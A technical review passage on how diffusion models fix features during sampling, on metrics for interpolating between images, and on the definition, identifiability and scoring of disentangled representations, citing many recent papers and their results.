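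Raya and Ambrogioni tested a different prediction, that the earliest part of sampling can be skipped. They started trained models from Gaussian noise at later and later timesteps and measured Fréchet Inception Distance. On datasets including CIFAR-10, celebrity faces and ImageNet, quality stayed roughly constant up to a point and then fell sharply. Starting late also helped when few steps were available, improving the score from 44.61 to 26.36 with five DDIM steps on CIFAR-10. These results fit symmetry breaking but are weaker evidence for it than the copying test. Early noisy images are almost Gaussian regardless of what happens later in sampling, so under many theories skipping them should barely affect quality.

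### Nested choices

Real images involve many choices, and some depend on others. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) proved when each choice becomes fixed for data made of separate clusters. Their experiment adds noise to a clean sample up to some time, then denoises it with the full model. One example has four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with a standard deviation of 1. After a little noise, a sample from the second cluster returns to that cluster. More noise hides the 200-unit gap between the first two clusters but not the 29,800-unit gap to the third, so the sample can return to either of the first two. With still more noise, it can end up in any of the four. Generation runs from high noise to low, so the model picks a side first and then a cluster.

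Li and Chen looked for such windows in Stable Diffusion 2.1 by generating 250 pictures of cars, adding varying amounts of noise on a scale of 500 steps, denoising them, and using CLIP to check which features had survived. Between steps 480 and 490, the share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25%. The car's size changed mostly between steps 470 and 490, and its colour changed less abruptly, mostly between 450 and 470. In 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, the share in which the person's sex stayed the same dropped from over 80% to about 50% between steps 80 and 84 of 100. The experiments support the idea of successive windows, but they can't confirm the formulas for where the windows lie, because nobody knows the distances between the relevant clusters in Stable Diffusion. Li and Chen note that their theorems require clearly separated groups, while features such as colour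 vary continuously. A later proof in *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) drops the assumptions about the shape of the clusters and also covers language models, which the new experiments used.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied artificial data built as a hierarchy of parts. A class determines a few large features, each of these determines several smaller ones, and so on down to the visible data. Recovering the class from a noisy sample means working back up through every level. The levels correct one another's errors when noise is below a threshold, but uncertainty grows at each level when noise is above it. With many levels, the class therefore goes from nearly certain to lost in a phase transition as noise crosses the threshold. Small features have few levels below them, so the chance of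 recovering them declines smoothly as noise increases.

This predicts that some small features of the original should survive in the new object even after enough noise to change the class, which a simple coarse-to-fine account would miss. Sclocchi and colleagues tested the prediction by adding noise to 10,000 ImageNet pictures, denoising them, and comparing the results with the originals in each layer of an image classifier. Similarity in the final layer dropped sharply near T/2, while similarity in the early layers, which respond to local detail, declined gradually. Past the transition, similarity was highest in the early layers. In one example, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears.

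A further prediction, from *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), is that in hierarchical data, unlike in plain clusters, changes in different parts of an image become correlated over longer distances near the transition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports this pattern in real images. With 344 starting images and 128 runs from each, correlations between changes in CLIP embeddings extended across the whole image at around 0.6T to 0.7T.

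### Measuring the window and intervening in it

In *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) locate these windows in trained models by tracking how much uncertainty about the class remains once x_t is known. For two classes, the rate at which this uncertainty changes depends on how plausible the less likely class still is and how differently the two classes would denoise x_t. The rate is low early on, when both classes would denoise x_t almost identically, and late on, when only one class is still plausible, so most of the uncertainty disappears in between. They found such windows in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an ImageNet model.

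Their analysis also shows that a window's sharpness depends partly on the noising process. As the number of dimensions grows, the window becomes narrow relative to the whole process under the mixing equation used here, but not under another common process that adds noise without shrinking the image.

The experiments that come closest to explaining the trajectory are those that change something inside the window. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an ImageNet transformer its class label only between 0.2T and 0.7T, and it produced a recognisable golden retriever. The result was much worse when they supplied the label only outside that interval, although both schedules provided it for half of the process. When they supplied the label for only 0.1T, intervals starting near 0.4T gave the fewest classification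 errors.

The researchers also limited each image patch's attention to nearby patches. Doing this throughout sampling produced several small dogs merged together. Allowing full attention between 0.2T and 0.7T preserved a single coherent dog better than allowing it only outside that window. The model therefore needs the label and long-range attention at about the same time, when distant parts of the image have to form a single object. The experiments don't identify which features or circuits use this information.

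The timing differs between models. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to finished pictures and denoised them, the class began to change near 0.5T in the ImageNet transformer but close to T in Stable Diffusion 3. They attribute this to Stable Diffusion 3 being the stronger model. The two models also use different noise schedules, so the same fraction of T can correspond to different amounts of noise.

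### Averaging a concept as the space changes

Because the meaning of h-space shifts during denoising, *Diffusion Mental Averages* computes a separate average of a concept at each timestep. The method starts with 1,000 random noises and one prompt, such as "astronaut". It averages their bottleneck activations, then uses 300 optimisation steps to adjust each noisy image so that its activations move closer to the average. It repeats this procedure after each denoising step for the first 10 of 20 sampling steps, then lets the sampler finish normally. The images become similar in pose and layout first and in smaller features later, and any of them can serve as the average. One concept takes about ten hours on a single graphics card.

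These averages are sharp, whereas averaging finished images produces a blur. In a test on 12 concepts, the average LPIPS distance between repeated results was 0.13, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for two adapted methods that condense datasets into representative images. Much of this consistency comes from the method's design, which pushes every image towards the same activations. The averages were only slightly closer to ordinary samples than the other methods' results were, at a distance of 0.66 compared with 0.67 and 0.69.

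The results make it easy to see what a model tends to produce. "Freedom" became the Statue of Liberty, "Italy" became a Venetian canal in all four versions of Stable Diffusion tested, and "soldier" became a man in two of them. The results do not show how a model came to associate Italy with canals.

Averaging can also hide variety in what the model draws. The average for "fan" showed only an electric fan, although the model draws other kinds too. To recover these, the method groups finished images by their CLIP embeddings, because activations in h-space vary too much across timesteps to give stable groups. Averaging within a group often still gave an image that did not represent the group, so the method fine-tunes a small add-on to the model for each group before averaging.

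## Shortest paths between images under other Riemannian metrics

Halfway along a straight line between two portraits, every pixel is the mean of the two originals, so the picture shows two faint faces on top of each other. A path through realistic images has to curve around such blends. Researchers look for these paths by choosing a metric and computing a shortest path under it, so the result depends on the metric. Several of these metrics do not use the bottleneck, unlike Park and colleagues' metric, which is pulled back from h-space.

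### Why pulling back pixel distance gives pixel blends

The obvious metric on noise space is image distance pulled back through the deterministic sampler. The sampler turns each starting noise x_T into one image, so a path through noise space produces a path of images. Under this pullback metric, the length of the noise path is the ordinary length of the image path.

Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, prove that this metric is useless for interpolation because its shortest paths decode to cross-fades. The shortest path between two images in pixel space is a straight segment, along which one image fades into the other. The sampler is invertible, so each image on that segment comes from exactly one starting noise. These noises form a path that is as long under this metric as the segment is in pixel space, and no path between the same endpoints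 can be shorter. The path may look curved in noise space, but the metric is still flat.

A VAE avoids this problem by having fewer latent numbers than pixels. Suppose the realistic images lie on a circle of radius 1 and the decoder takes one number, the angle. A path from 0 to 90 degrees must then follow the arc, which is 1.57 long. If the decoder also takes the radius, the path can follow the straight chord, which is only 1.41 long but has its midpoint 0.71 from the centre, well inside the circle. A diffusion model always has these extra numbers, because its noise has as many dimensions as its image. It rarely generates the blends in the middle, since they come from a thin region of noise space, but a shortest path passes through them.

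The argument does not carry over directly to the pullback from h-space, because the map from x_t to h_t is not an invertible map between spaces of equal dimension. In the face model, the bottleneck has fewer dimensions than the image, so many noisy images share the same activations. In Stable Diffusion, it has more dimensions than the compressed image, so the possible activations form a surface within h-space, and a straight line between two of them will usually leave that surface. Even where a straight line in h-space is possible, the corresponding images need not be pixel blends.

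Latent diffusion models also complicate the original argument. The shortest path is a straight blend of compressed images only when measuring distance between those compressed images. Measuring distance between the final pixels raises a problem, because the VAE's decoder produces the 786,432 numbers of a 512 by 512 colour picture from 16,384 numbers and so cannot produce most pixel blends.

### Comparing distributions of clean images

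Karczewski and colleagues instead start from the sampler that adds fresh noise, which can produce many clean images from one x_t. Each x_t therefore defines a probability distribution over x_0. The Fisher-Rao metric measures a small step in x_t by how much it changes this distribution. The squared length of the step is about twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the distribution before the step to the one after it, where the divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) had already used this metric for decoders that output distributions.

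Applying the metric to x_T alone fails, this time because pure noise contains almost no trace of any image. Every x_T leads to nearly the same distribution, that of the whole dataset, and all distances are close to zero. Choosing one intermediate timestep would be arbitrary, so the researchers make the timestep an extra coordinate. Each point in their "latent spacetime" is a pair (x_t, t), and a path can change the amount of noise as well as the noisy image. A clean image x is the point (x, 0), whose distribution puts all its probability on x.

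A one-dimensional example shows why shortest paths pass through noise. Suppose that clean values have a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and that two points in spacetime stand for narrow Gaussians with means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.1. Under the Fisher-Rao metric, the length of a shift in the mean is the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation, so the direct path has length 10. A path that widens the Gaussian to a standard deviation of 0.7 (length 2.75), shifts it (1.43) and narrows it again (2.75) has a total length of 6.9. The shortest path changes the mean and standard deviation together, reaching a standard deviation of 0.37, and has length 5.6. With images, the equivalent path adds enough noise to hide what is specific to the first image, then removes it to reveal the second.

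No simple formula gives the distribution over clean photographs, but the metric can be computed without one. Expanding the square in the Gaussian noise density shows that every distribution in the spacetime has the form

p(x_0 | x_t) ∝ q(x_0) · exp(η · (x_0, ‖x_0‖²))

Here q is the density of clean images, and η depends only on the point in spacetime:

η = (√α_t · x_t / (1 − α_t), −α_t / (2(1 − α_t)))

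Statisticians call such a set of distributions an exponential family. In an exponential family, Fisher-Rao lengths require only η and the averages μ of the quantities it multiplies, in this case x_0 and ‖x_0‖². For a path divided into points numbered by n, the estimated length is

length ≈ Σ √[(η_{n+1} − η_n) · (μ_{n+1} − μ_n)]

The average of x_0 is the predicted image P_t. The average of ‖x_0‖² is ‖P_t‖² plus (1 − α_t)/√α_t times the divergence of P_t. The divergence is the sum of the derivatives of each entry of P_t with respect to the matching entry of x_t, and it can be estimated with a single random vector. Each point on the path therefore needs one pass through the denoiser and one derivative, without running the sampler.

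To connect two images, Karczewski and colleagues draw a smooth curve with 8 adjustable nodes, evaluate it at 16 points, and take 200 gradient steps to shorten it. This takes about six minutes with the largest version of their ImageNet model. They can't use clean images as endpoints, because clean images correspond to point masses, and two different point masses are infinitely far apart. They therefore first move both images to a noise level with a standard deviation of 0.37, which is large relative to the compressed images' own standard deviation of about 0.5. As a result, the measured distance depends on the chosen noise level and ignores the finest detail.

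### What the spacetime paths look like

The shortest paths between less similar images pass through noisier points. The researchers call the length of such a path the Diffusion Edit Distance and compared it with two established measures, LPIPS and SSIM, on 20 image pairs from each of ten ImageNet classes. Its correlation with LPIPS was −7%, so it is almost unrelated to perceptual difference as LPIPS measures it. Its correlation with SSIM was 53%. SSIM rises as images become more alike, while a distance should fall, so the positive figure presumably comes from reversing SSIM's scale.

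They also compared the deterministic sampler's path with the shortest spacetime path between the same endpoints. In the ImageNet model, the two looked almost identical, though the shortest path seemed to add information slightly earlier. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search for the shortest path started from the sampler's own path and could take only tiny steps without breaking down.

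Success is easier to judge in a test on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule. Two angles describe its shape, and a known function gives the energy of each shape. The task is to get from one low-energy shape to another without passing through high-energy ones. Karczewski and colleagues computed one spacetime path and used the distributions along it to guide 1,000 random trajectories. The highest energy on each trajectory averaged 37.4, close to the lowest possible value of 36.4. The best competing method averaged 42.5 and needed 1.29 billion energy evaluations, compared with 32 million for the new method, including those for its training data. The result is convincing for this problem, but photographs have far more than two dimensions and no known energy function.

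### Measuring how fast the score changes

Other metrics come from the score. Realistic images fill a tiny part of image space, and researchers often picture them as a curved surface called the data manifold. Near this surface, the score points back towards it. The score changes little along the surface but quickly in directions that lead away from it.

This suggests measuring a step by how much it changes the score. If J = ∂score(x_t, t) / ∂x_t is the Jacobian of the score, the squared length of a small step v is

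‖v‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

For example, suppose the data lie close to a horizontal line, with a variance of 1 along the line and 0.01 across it. If the distribution is Gaussian, the score at the point (a, b) is (−a, −100b), so J is diagonal with entries −1 and −100. A step of 0.1 along the line then has a length of 0.1, while a step of 0.1 across the line has a length of 10.

Noise weakens this contrast. Under the mixing equation, the two variances become 1 and 0.109 when α_t = 0.9, and a step off the line is only 9 times as long as a step along it. At α_t = 0.5 it is twice as long, and near T the metric is almost the same as ordinary distance. The shortest path between two points is still straight in this example because J is the same everywhere, and paths bend only where the data surface changes direction.

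Saito and Matsubara (2025) introduced this metric in *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* and wrote that it is not the pullback of any existing metric. Their later paper, *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025), describes the same formula as the pullback of ordinary distance through the score, which is correct by definition. That paper concludes that shortest paths are straight lines in score space.

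The score has as many dimensions as x_t, so the flatness argument applies here too. It is less of a problem here, because a straight line in score space is generally curved in noise space and need not decode to a pixel blend. But the conclusion about straight lines can't hold everywhere, because the score is zero at every peak of the density. Two separate peaks therefore map to the same point in score space, yet no path between them keeps the score at zero all the way.

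Other researchers use the score differently. *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (2025) counts a step as longer where the probability density is lower, which draws shortest paths towards dense regions. *Trajectory Planning without Trajectory Data* (2026) uses the size of the score as a sign of distance from the data, and builds a metric that penalises paths that leave the data. *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions* (2026) trains a network to output a metric directly, which avoids differentiating the score.

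### Testing the score metric on images

Both of Saito and Matsubara's papers invert two images with DDIM to an intermediate timestep, connect the noisy images with a path, shorten the path by adjusting the points in between, and denoise every point. The later paper minimises the sum of the squared differences between the scores of neighbouring points, which requires no explicit Jacobian.

Spherical interpolation is both the starting path and the main baseline. It follows an arc, which keeps the noise at its usual strength, while a straight line passes through weaker noise. In Stable Diffusion, an array of pure noise has a length of about 128, but the midpoint of two independent arrays has a length of about 91. Such weak noise was rare at that timestep in the denoiser's training, which helps to explain why straight interpolation gives blurry pictures.

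The first paper compared methods on only four Stable Diffusion examples. The new metric scored higher than spherical interpolation on CLIP-based measures of realism (0.716 against 0.704) and cleanness (0.818 against 0.765). A baseline called NAO, which adjusts the strength of the noise along the path, scored slightly higher than the new metric on fidelity to the prompt (0.815 against 0.810) but reconstructed the original images much less accurately. Four examples are too few to give much weight to score differences of this size. On handwritten digits, a straight path from a 3 to a 7 suddenly produced a 9, while the shortest path changed the digit more gradually.

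The first paper avoids t = 0 because shortest paths there gave poor results. Saito and Matsubara attribute the poor results to a very rugged score, which probably arises because the model has memorised individual training images. The later paper adds that the data surface is extremely thin at t = 0 and that the score is poorly trained away from that surface. In one interpolation between faces at t = 0, a second face appeared behind the first and merged with it. Interpolation also failed at T, where the metric contains little information about the data. The best pictures came from timesteps between 0.4T and 0.6T.

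The later paper reports a much larger test, which began with a C-shaped set of points in two dimensions, where the density along a path is easy to check. Over 50 pairs of endpoints, the density varied less along the score metric's paths (a standard deviation of 0.070) than along spherical paths (0.083) or density-weighted ones (0.107). As intended, the score metric's paths ran alongside the C without bending toward its densest part.

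Saito and Matsubara then interpolated between images in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 90 pairs from a morphing benchmark, 100 pairs of celebrity faces and 100 pairs of cats or dogs. The score metric had the lowest (best) Fréchet Inception Distance on every set. For the animals, the distance was 21.0, compared with 25.8 for density-weighted paths and 26.1 for spherical ones. For the faces, the distances were 32.5, 36.0 and 37.8, in the same order. Images along the density-weighted paths looked smoother and lost fine texture, which fits earlier evidence that images in dense regions tend to lack detail.

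Part of this advantage comes from a separate step that fits the text embedding to each pair of images before interpolation. Optimising a path does not change its endpoints, so it cannot affect how accurately they are reconstructed. In the first paper, the new metric had the same reconstruction error as spherical interpolation. In the later paper, its error was less than half that of spherical interpolation on one part of the morphing benchmark, a difference that only the fitted prompt can explain.

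A test on video shows how much the fitted prompt matters. Saito and Matsubara took three consecutive frames from each of 103 clips, interpolated between the first and third, and compared the result with the real middle frame. Each cell below gives mean squared error in thousandths, followed by LPIPS, and lower is better for both.

| Method | Fitted prompt | Natural scenes | People | Indoor and outdoor views |
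|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spherical | no | 15.4 / 0.487 | 6.1 / 0.320 | 6.1 / 0.301 |
| Score metric | no | 13.5 / 0.500 | 5.0 / 0.350 | 6.0 / 0.325 |
| Spherical | yes | 9.9 / 0.355 | 2.6 / 0.200 | 3.8 / 0.200 |
| Density-weighted | yes | 13.3 / 0.334 | 3.4 / 0.184 | 5.9 / 0.229 |
| Score metric | yes | 8.8 / 0.318 | 2.0 / 0.170 | 2.8 / 0.178 |

Without the fitted prompt, the score metric had a lower squared error than spherical interpolation but a worse LPIPS on all three sets. With the prompt, the score metric was best on every measure, and its squared error was 11% to 27% lower than spherical interpolation's. The metric seems to help, but the paper's main comparison, which uses a fitted prompt for the score metric but not for spherical interpolation, makes the benefit look much larger. The search is also slow, at about 393 seconds per pair of images.

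Another weakness of these measures is that scores tended to improve at timesteps closer to zero, although the pictures looked worse. Saito and Matsubara explain that interpolation at these timesteps behaves more like blending pixels or patches, which distorts objects without greatly increasing the measured error.

They also applied the metric to classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates a prompt's effect on the score and can push images away from realistic ones. Their correction weakens the part of the push that is long under the metric. Over 30,000 images at a typical guidance strength, it improved Fréchet Inception Distance from 14.29 to 13.81 without changing how well the images matched their prompts, but generation took about three times as much computation. The improvement was larger at stronger guidance, from 17.28 to 16.04. This test doesn't depend on interpolation,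 so it gives some independent support to the idea that the metric separates realistic changes from unrealistic ones.

### From pairs of images to motion

*Walking the Score Manifold* (Tauberschmidt, Moser and colleagues, 2026) uses the same score metric to train models of things that change over time. Training data usually consist of snapshots, so a model has to learn to get from one to the next without data on what happens in between. A straight line between snapshots can pass through impossible states, so the paper connects them with paths that are short under that metric.

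Searching for a new path between every pair of snapshots would take too long. They therefore train a network φ once to bend a straight line between the points a and b:

γ(s) = (1 − s) · a + s · b + s(1 − s) · φ(a, b, s)

The factor s(1 − s) is zero at both ends, so the path always starts at a and ends at b. As in the image experiments, the method first moves both snapshots to a slightly noisy level, where the score is better behaved. A second network then learns the velocity along these paths and can generate states for any time.

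One experiment uses the Gray-Scott equations, which describe two reacting chemicals that form patterns. The simulation can run in finer time steps than the training data, so the true states between snapshots are known. Over eight trajectories, the relative error was 0.019 for the score-based paths and 0.055 for straight lines. This is stronger evidence than a picture-quality score because it compares each path with the true states.

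Plausible states are not always correct, however. With snapshots twice as far apart, a model trained on score-based paths had an error of 0.115, compared with 0.177 for one trained on straight lines. A neural ordinary differential equation, which learns the motion by fitting whole trajectories, had an error of only 0.060, but its states had the least realistic mix of coarse and fine patterns of the three models. Tauberschmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the score alone cannot guarantee the true motion, because it describes which states are likely, and many different motions can pass through the same likely states.

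The benefit also varied between kinds of data. For ethanol molecules, neural differential equations and models trained on straight lines both produced bonds about a third of their true length between snapshots, while the score-based model kept a realistic shape. The researchers had also encouraged smooth transitions and even speed in that experiment, so the metric may not account for all of the improvement. On short videos of people moving, straight and score-based paths gave the same LPIPS of 0.103 when predicting five frames ahead, better than an earlier model's 0.125.

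### Meaningful factors or the shape of the data

Two portraits usually differ in identity, age, pose and lighting, and a path between them changes all of these together, so a smooth interpolation does not isolate a factor that a person would name. The interpolation experiments measure whether the pictures look realistic, change evenly and match a real middle frame. None of them tests whether a path changes only one property, or whether a step from the path has the same effect on a third image.

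The score metric can even give a shorter length to a change that mixes properties than to a change in one property alone. In the earlier example of glasses and age, each had a variance of 5 and their covariance was 4. For a Gaussian distribution, J is minus the inverse of the covariance matrix. Adding one unit of glasses without changing age has a length of 0.71. Adding one unit of glasses and 0.8 units of age has a length of only 0.20, because the two are correlated. The shorter length correctly reflects that the mixed change is more typical of the data, but an editor who wants to add only glasses needs the longer step.

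Like PCA, the metric still cannot single out the glasses axis if glasses and age vary equally and independently, because a step then has the same length in every direction. In Stable Diffusion, Saito and Matsubara found hundreds of singular values of J near zero at low noise. This suggests that an image can vary realistically in a few hundred directions, but it does not show what those directions mean or which of them belong together.

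The molecular experiment is different because its coordinates are two angles whose meaning chemists already knew. With photographs, someone has to supply that meaning separately, for example with labels or assumptions about how the underlying factors vary.

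## What disentanglement means, how it is scored and when it can be guaranteed

Researchers agree that each part of a disentangled representation should correspond to one underlying factor of variation, but they have no agreed formal definition. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) uses a common informal definition, that changing a single factor of the data should change a single part of the representation. In a set of drawn shapes, for example, enlarging a shape should change one number in its representation without changing the numbers for position and colour.

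### Independence, orthogonality and clean edits

The numbers in a disentangled code can be statistically dependent. In the earlier example, glasses and age are correlated, but a code with one number for each is still disentangled. It is also possible for independent numbers to be entangled. If the data in that example are Gaussian, the two principal components are independent, but each mixes glasses with age.

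*From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) compares two formal definitions of disentanglement. Geometric disentanglement requires that small steps along different latent coordinates move the output in orthogonal directions. Statistical disentanglement requires that the density of the outputs split into a product, with one function for each coordinate. Neither condition implies the other. Parabolic coordinates, x₁ = (z₁² − z₂²)/2 and x₂ = z₁z₂, meet only the geometric condition, while the map x₁ = exp(z₁ + z₂), x₂ = exp(z₂ − z₁) meets only the statistical one.

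Polar coordinates meet both conditions, but they fail the stricter definition that Allen (2026) proposes in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*. Allen requires that movements along different coordinates be perpendicular and that the size of the movement along one coordinate not depend on the others. Polar coordinates fail the second requirement because a turn of 0.1 radians moves a point by 0.1 at radius 1 and by 0.2 at radius 2.

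A clean-looking edit is not enough to show disentanglement under any of these definitions. It shows only that the decoder responds to one direction as desired in the images tested. Many other directions in the same space may also change the smile. Even when a code number reliably measures a property, changing that number may not change the property consistently. Galperin and Köthe compared separate training runs of an invertible generator that learns to put the most important information first. About six of its leading code numbers matched almost perfectly across runs, with squared correlations of at least 0.95. The image changes that the code numbers produced agreed less well, with squared cosines ranging from 0.87 down to 0.54 even for the six best matches.

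### Why images alone cannot settle the factors

Suppose that pictures of a disc depend on two independent factors, size a and brightness b, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating these coordinates by 45 degrees gives

u = (a + b) / √2 and v = (b − a) / √2

Both new coordinates have variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. The pair (u, v) therefore has the same distribution as (a, b), but raising u by 1 raises both size and brightness by 0.71.

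Suppose one decoder draws a disc from (a, b), and a second receives (u, v), rotates it back to (a, b) and draws the same disc. The two decoders produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so nobody can tell from the pictures which pair of factors is the real one. A code that is disentangled for one decoder is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this problem remains even with unlimited data.

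Locatello and colleagues proved this for any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. The factors need not be Gaussian. If they are uniform, for example, one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back.

The result also applies to the starting noise of a diffusion model. Separately trained models tend to turn the same noise into similar images, which makes the noise a reproducible code. But rotated noise has the same distribution as the original, so its Gaussian form is no reason to expect its axes to match size, age or any other factor. To mark this difference, Galperin and Köthe call a representation statistically identifiable if repeated training returns the same features, and structurally identifiable if those features match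 the factors that generated the data.

To recover the true factors despite the theorem, a researcher must make assumptions about both the model and the data. The model must favour some solutions over others, and the data must be such that the favoured solution is the true one. In independent component analysis, for example, if two independent uniform factors pass through a linear map, the data fill a parallelogram whose edges reveal the factors. If the map can be nonlinear, other solutions fit equally well. If the map is linear but the factors are Gaussian, the data form an ellipse, and a rotation of the factors is again impossible to detect.

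Restricting the decoder can also produce a unique answer. Allen proves that factors meeting his two conditions are unique except for their order and sign. He also explains why VAEs often disentangle to some degree. Their encoders usually treat the errors in different code numbers as uncorrelated. In the linear Gaussian case, this rules out every rotation except the one that gives the principal components, provided their variances differ. Principal components can mix glasses with age, so the unique answer isn't always the one an editor wants.

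The theorem leaves open whether real images have enough structure for some method to disentangle their factors in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 VAEs, using six training objectives, six strengths for each, 50 random seeds and seven datasets with known factors. The objective explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the remainder came from the random seed.

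Some of these models scored well, but finding them required labels. When the researchers used labels to choose an objective and strength, their choice did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time with a new seed on the same dataset, but only 59.3% of the time on a different dataset. All of these models were VAEs with ten-number codes, and the images were mostly simple. A similar sensitivity appears in diffusion autoencoders, in which an encoder produces a compact code that guides a diffusion model. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion autoencoder with 25 seeds and found similar reconstructions but substantially different disentanglement.

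### A guarantee for diffusion models when one factor is known

Wang, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?*, avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the learner observes one of the factors. Their model of the data is

X = α · ψ(Z, G) + N

Here Z is the content, G is the style, ψ combines them into a clean observation, and N is a small amount of Gaussian noise. In voice conversion, for example, Z might be the words and G the speaker. Each training recording is labeled with its speaker, but no two speakers say the same sentence.

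The theory requires that content and style be independent and that the clean observation determine both. It also requires several functions to be smooth. The diffusion model receives the noisy observation, the style and a learned code Ẑ, and training minimises

denoising error + γ · max(0, I(Ẑ; X) − ρ)

The mutual information I(Ẑ; X) measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the observation. Its limit, ρ, is set close to the amount of information that the true content carries. Since the denoiser already receives the style, a code that repeats it wastes some of this capacity. By the main theorem, the best code shares almost no information with the style.

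As stated, one of the smoothness conditions cannot be met by any data in which both content and style vary. Let λ_z and λ_g be the largest factors by which the functions that read content and style from an observation can stretch a distance, and let λ_ψ be the same for the function that combines content and style into an observation. The theorem requires λ_ψ(λ_z + λ_g) to be about 1 when there is little noise. If only the content changes, the observation moves by at most λ_ψ times that change, and reading the content back stretches this movement by at most λ_z. Recovering the original change therefore requires λ_ψλ_z to be at least 1. The same argument for style requires λ_ψλ_g to be at least 1, so λ_ψ(λ_z + λ_g) must be at least 2. The general theorem needs a weaker condition before it guarantees anything.

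Even a code that is independent of style may fail to preserve content. Suppose a picture shows a 0 or a 1 in red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. A code could record only whether the picture is in the group "red 0 or blue 1" or the group "red 1 or blue 0". This code is independent of colour, carries exactly one bit, and determines the digit once the colour is known. But keeping the code fixed and switching the colour from red to blue turns a 0 into a 1.

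Wang and colleagues call this content distortion and propose two remedies. The first is to create a second version of each training example with the same content and a new style, then compute the code from that version. This requires already knowing how to change the style without changing the content. The second is to assume a simpler model of the data, X = A_Z·Z + A_G·G, in which content and style occupy perpendicular subspaces that together fill the space. The score then splits into a content part and a style part, and content distortion cannot occur.

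### How much data the guarantee needs

For the linear model, Wang and colleagues prove that training recovers the two subspaces. The proof assumes infinitely wide two-layer networks and adds a loss that makes the style part explain as much of the score as it can. With n samples in d dimensions, the squared error in the content subspace is at most a constant times

√(d⁵ · log³ n / n)

The constant depends on how strongly the content part of the score varies. The bound on the information shared by code and style is proportional to the square root of this expression. If we ignore the logarithms, halving the subspace bound takes 4 times as many samples, and halving the information bound takes 16 times as many. A further bound, on how far edited samples depart from the correct distribution, shrinks only as n^(−1/32), so halving it takes about 4 billion times as many samples.

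These are upper limits, and real training may do much better. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, d is 784 and d⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁴, while the MNIST training set has only 60,000 images, so the bounds cannot explain why training succeeds even on simple image datasets.

### What the experiments tested

The closest test of the linear theory used a wide two-layer network and artificial data from Gaussian mixtures. In four trials for each noise schedule, the method recovered the content subspace with a normalised error below 0.1 when the extra loss was strong enough and the sample was large enough. The error fell as the sample grew, as the theory predicts.

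On MNIST, the content was the digit and the style was the background colour. The model had to colour greyscale digits without training on matched greyscale and coloured pairs. Without the extra loss it copied its input, but with the loss it applied the requested colour and kept the digit's shape. On CIFAR-10, the style was a random colour shift that the model had to remove. The researchers added the colours and shifts, so content and style were independent by construction. These tests support using the extra loss but do not show that the assumptions hold for the factors in ordinary photographs.

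In the speech experiment, Wang and colleagues used an existing diffusion model to convert emotional speech to the voices of chosen target speakers, then trained a classifier to recognise the emotion. Average accuracy reached 97.2%, which they report as 25.7% better than without conversion, and it rose with the number of target speakers. This is useful but indirect evidence that the model separates speaker from emotion, because varied voices can make a classifier more robust even if the separation is imperfect.

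Few practical methods meet the conditions. The Gaussian-mixture experiment satisfies all of the linear model's assumptions except infinite width. The coloured digits have a known, independent style but do not fit the linear model. Voice conversion has known speakers, but the independence is only approximate because people express emotions differently.

The theory does not cover the methods for finding directions in a pretrained U-Net. PCA and the Jacobian methods use no observed factors, and directions from labelled faces rely on attributes that are often correlated. None of these methods learns a code of limited capacity. A diffusion autoencoder has such a code, but this theorem can apply to it only if one of the factors is supplied.

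### How the scores are calculated

Most disentanglement scores need images whose true factors are known, so researchers often use artificial datasets such as Shapes3D. Its 480,000 images show an object in a room and vary in six factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation. Unless noted otherwise, the versions of the scores below follow *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020).

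The **FactorVAE score** tests whether holding a factor fixed also holds part of the code fixed. Each round picks a factor, fixes its value, and encodes 64 images in which everything else varies. It then finds the number in the code whose variance across those images is smallest relative to its usual variance. After 10,000 rounds, a simple classifier assigns each number in the code to the factor it most often accompanied. The score is this classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new rounds.

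The **mutual information gap (MIG)** measures how much more information one number in the code carries about a factor than any other number does. For each factor, it subtracts the second-highest mutual information from the highest and divides by the factor's entropy, a measure of its total uncertainty. If a factor has 2 bits of entropy and the two best numbers share 1.6 and 0.4 bits with it, the gap is 0.6. If both share 1.2 bits, the gap is zero. MIG is the average gap over all factors.

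**DCI** stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts by training a predictor for each factor and recording how much the predictor relies on each code number. Suppose that two factors and three numbers give this importance matrix:

| Factor | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Size | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

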